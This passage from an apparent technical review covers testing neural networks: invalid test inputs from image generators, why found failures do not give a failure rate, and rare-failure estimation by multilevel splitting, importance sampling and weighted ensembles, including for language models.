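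Schwinn and colleagues measured the variety of failures on one model by recording which pairs of original and wrong class occurred at least once. Jitter covered considerably more pairs than the DLR loss or Jitter without noise. But it also found more failures, leaving the model with 47.85% accuracy against 51.29% for the DLR loss, and a larger set of failures will usually cover more pairs even if it is just as repetitive. They compared only untargeted losses, whereas a targeted attack that runs one search per wrong class tries every class by design.

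### When the model is right and the test is wrong

Tools that generate new images often have no strict perturbation budget, so they can change an image's correct label. If a tool turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier outputs "6", the test records a failure even though the classifier is right.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, recruited 220 people to check the output of five test generators. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, all starting from images of the digit 5. Four of the tools also produced 20 for ImageNet, starting from pictures of pizza. Two people either labelled each image or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can recognise it as belonging to the task. They then checked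 whether the valid images kept their original label.

The first figure in the table is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those that kept their label. Both exclude images on which the two people disagreed.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
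| SINVAD | The input code of an image-generating network | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The inner layers of an image-generating network | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves that form a digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Of the failures SINVAD reported on SVHN, 90% were valid images, but only 9% of those kept their label, so about 8% of the reported failures were real mistakes by the model. Two automatic validators accepted all of these images. Such validators check whether an image resembles the training data, so they cannot detect when a 5 has become a convincing 1.

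Most of the evidence links invalid tests to how a tool generates images. DeepJanus used the same objective on both digit datasets, but 93% of its valid images kept their label on MNIST and only 9% did on SVHN. It generates black-and-white outlines, which suit MNIST but don't resemble the photographs of house numbers in SVHN.

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations also differed, although both use the classifier's softmax outputs to move towards an error and both used BigGAN to generate images for ImageNet. People accepted all of the images from Feature Perturbations but only 60% of those from SINVAD. That 60% is six of the ten SINVAD images on which the two assessors agreed; they disagreed about ten more. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better because it keeps the generating network's internal values within the range seen in training.

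Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran SINVAD on ImageNet with its original, simpler image generator instead of BigGAN. The tool caused a misclassification for 100% of the starting images, but its output included plain black images. By success rate alone, it would have ranked first of the four tools in the study.

The 2025 study did not ask people for labels, so it cannot show how many images kept their original label. It used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing the features that a neural network extracts from them. Mzoughi and colleagues report that the tools finding more failures tended to produce less natural images. The ImageNet figures support this, with a difference score of 0.94 for SINVAD and scores of 0.30 and 0.22 for the two tools with the lowest failure rates, 32% and 34%. The pattern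 does not hold on MNIST, where AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate, 99.1%, and the smallest difference, 0.12.

Neither study changed the objective while keeping the generator fixed. Tsai's experiment did, and its spotted 1s and 7s suggest that the objective can also affect which failures are found. But a binary error signal would still select images whose correct answer has changed, as any search for wrong answers does.

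The share of false failures grows as the model improves. Suppose 1% of a tool's images have changed class, and the classifier labels all of these correctly, so they are recorded as false failures. If the classifier also gets 10% of the remaining images wrong, about 9% of the recorded failures are false. If it gets only 0.1% of them wrong, about 91% are false. This fits Riccio and Tonella's earlier finding that misclassified test images were more likely to be invalid when the model under test was good.

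A limit on the total distance from the original image would help keep images recognisable when tools alter pixels. Riccio and Tonella note that the pixel tools they tested either had no limit or limited only each separate change, which meant small changes could add up to an unrecognisable picture.

### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

A failure rate is the probability that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution causes an error. The failures a search returns do not measure this probability, because the search selected inputs that were likely to fail.

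The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to run random inputs and count the failures. If the rate is p and the tester runs n inputs, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, which takes about 100 million runs if the rate is one in a million.

When failures are rare, finding them through ordinary testing is impractical outside simulation. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car company that can tolerate at most one at-fault accident per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident that its car meets this standard, the company would have to drive it for at least 100 million miles.

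### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses a continuous objective to break a rare event into a series of common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to image classifiers under random perturbations within a budget, with the logit margin as the score.

1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
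2. Set a level that the best 100 reach, for example a margin of −8. The chance of reaching this level is about one in ten.
3. Copy those 100 until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin below the level. This produces fresh samples from the part of the budget above the level.
4. Find the level that the best 100 of the new samples reach, perhaps −6, and repeat until the level reaches 0, where the model starts to make errors.
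5. Multiply the shares from all the stages to get the failure rate.

Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a rate of one in a million. If the 1,000 samples at each stage were independent, the squared relative error of each stage would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The squared errors of the six stages add up to 0.054, so the final estimate would have a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

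The random steps also use model runs. With 250 steps per copy, refreshing the samples five times takes 1.25 million runs, so splitting needs about fifteen times fewer runs than plain sampling at this failure rate. The gap grows quickly as failures become rarer. To reach a relative error of 33% at a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs 12 stages and about 2.75 million runs, while plain sampling would need about nine trillion.

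The binary error signal cannot replace the margin in this method because all 1,000 initial samples would almost certainly score 0, leaving no best 100 to copy. Cross-entropy could supply the early levels, but the last stage would need a separate check of the model's answer.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved formally which of 500 requirements the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 requirements that the network could violate and reported zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations even with ten billion samples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for a plain sampling run.

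The experiments also covered larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including one with about two million parameters. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to work, the two methods gave consistent estimates. Rarer failures and larger images needed more random steps, because copied samples still resemble one another until they have moved far enough. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if sampling is perfect at every level, which a limited number of steps cannot achieve.

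If a model has no failures within the budget, the level never reaches 0, so the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. In one experiment, that minimum was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Even a model with such a low failure rate can be vulnerable to someone who searches for failures. Webb and colleagues point out that failures may fill so little of the perturbation budget that random perturbations would essentially never hit them, yet a gradient search might find one directly. Testers can use robust accuracy if they expect an attacker and the failure rate if they expect chance disturbances.

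### Estimating a rate from pass-or-fail outcomes

Sometimes a tester can see only whether each test passed or failed, not by how much. Uesato and colleagues had this problem with two simulated agents, a car that must not hit a wall and a humanoid that must not fall. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 test episodes, about as many as in its whole training run, would be expected to show only about three falls.

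Uesato and colleagues learned a continuous objective from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed far more often. Using existing records from the agent's training, they trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

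The method estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. It accepts each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, then divides each observed failure by the acceptance probability. If the predictions for two conditions are 4% and 0.04%, the method accepts them with probabilities of 20% and 2%. The first condition gets ten times as many runs, but each of its failures counts a tenth as much. A final scaling step, which needs only the predictor and no further test episodes, turns the total into a failure rate.

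The table gives the number of test episodes. The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are the numbers needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
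| Estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. A search needs only one failure of any kind, whereas a rate estimate has to cover every kind, because each missed kind makes the model look safer than it is.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations like those where its earlier versions failed. The predicted probabilities can be far too high without causing problems, since only their relative sizes matter. But if the predictor gives a low probability to a dangerous situation, the method will seldom test it and will often underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their estimate if they find several failures, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

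The estimates can also help testers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. Selecting by the predictor-based estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

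### Splitting in language models

Parulekar and Liu based their search through a language model's activations on Webb and colleagues' approach. Their method needs a statistical description of typical activations. The estimate is therefore guaranteed to be unbiased only to the extent that this description matches the activations real inputs produce.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically give more samples to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in the target failure. In a standard weighted ensemble, a partly written answer with a weight of 0.01 might be split into ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

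The method uses the model's internal activations to judge which openings are likely to lead to a failure, so it needs only a binary failure signal, and the tester does not have to train a separate proposal model. On safety-related tasks with both small and large models, it made estimates of the failure rate more efficient and more reliable. With standard weights, poor guidance would not bias the estimate on average, but a single run could still miss every failure and give an estimate of zero.
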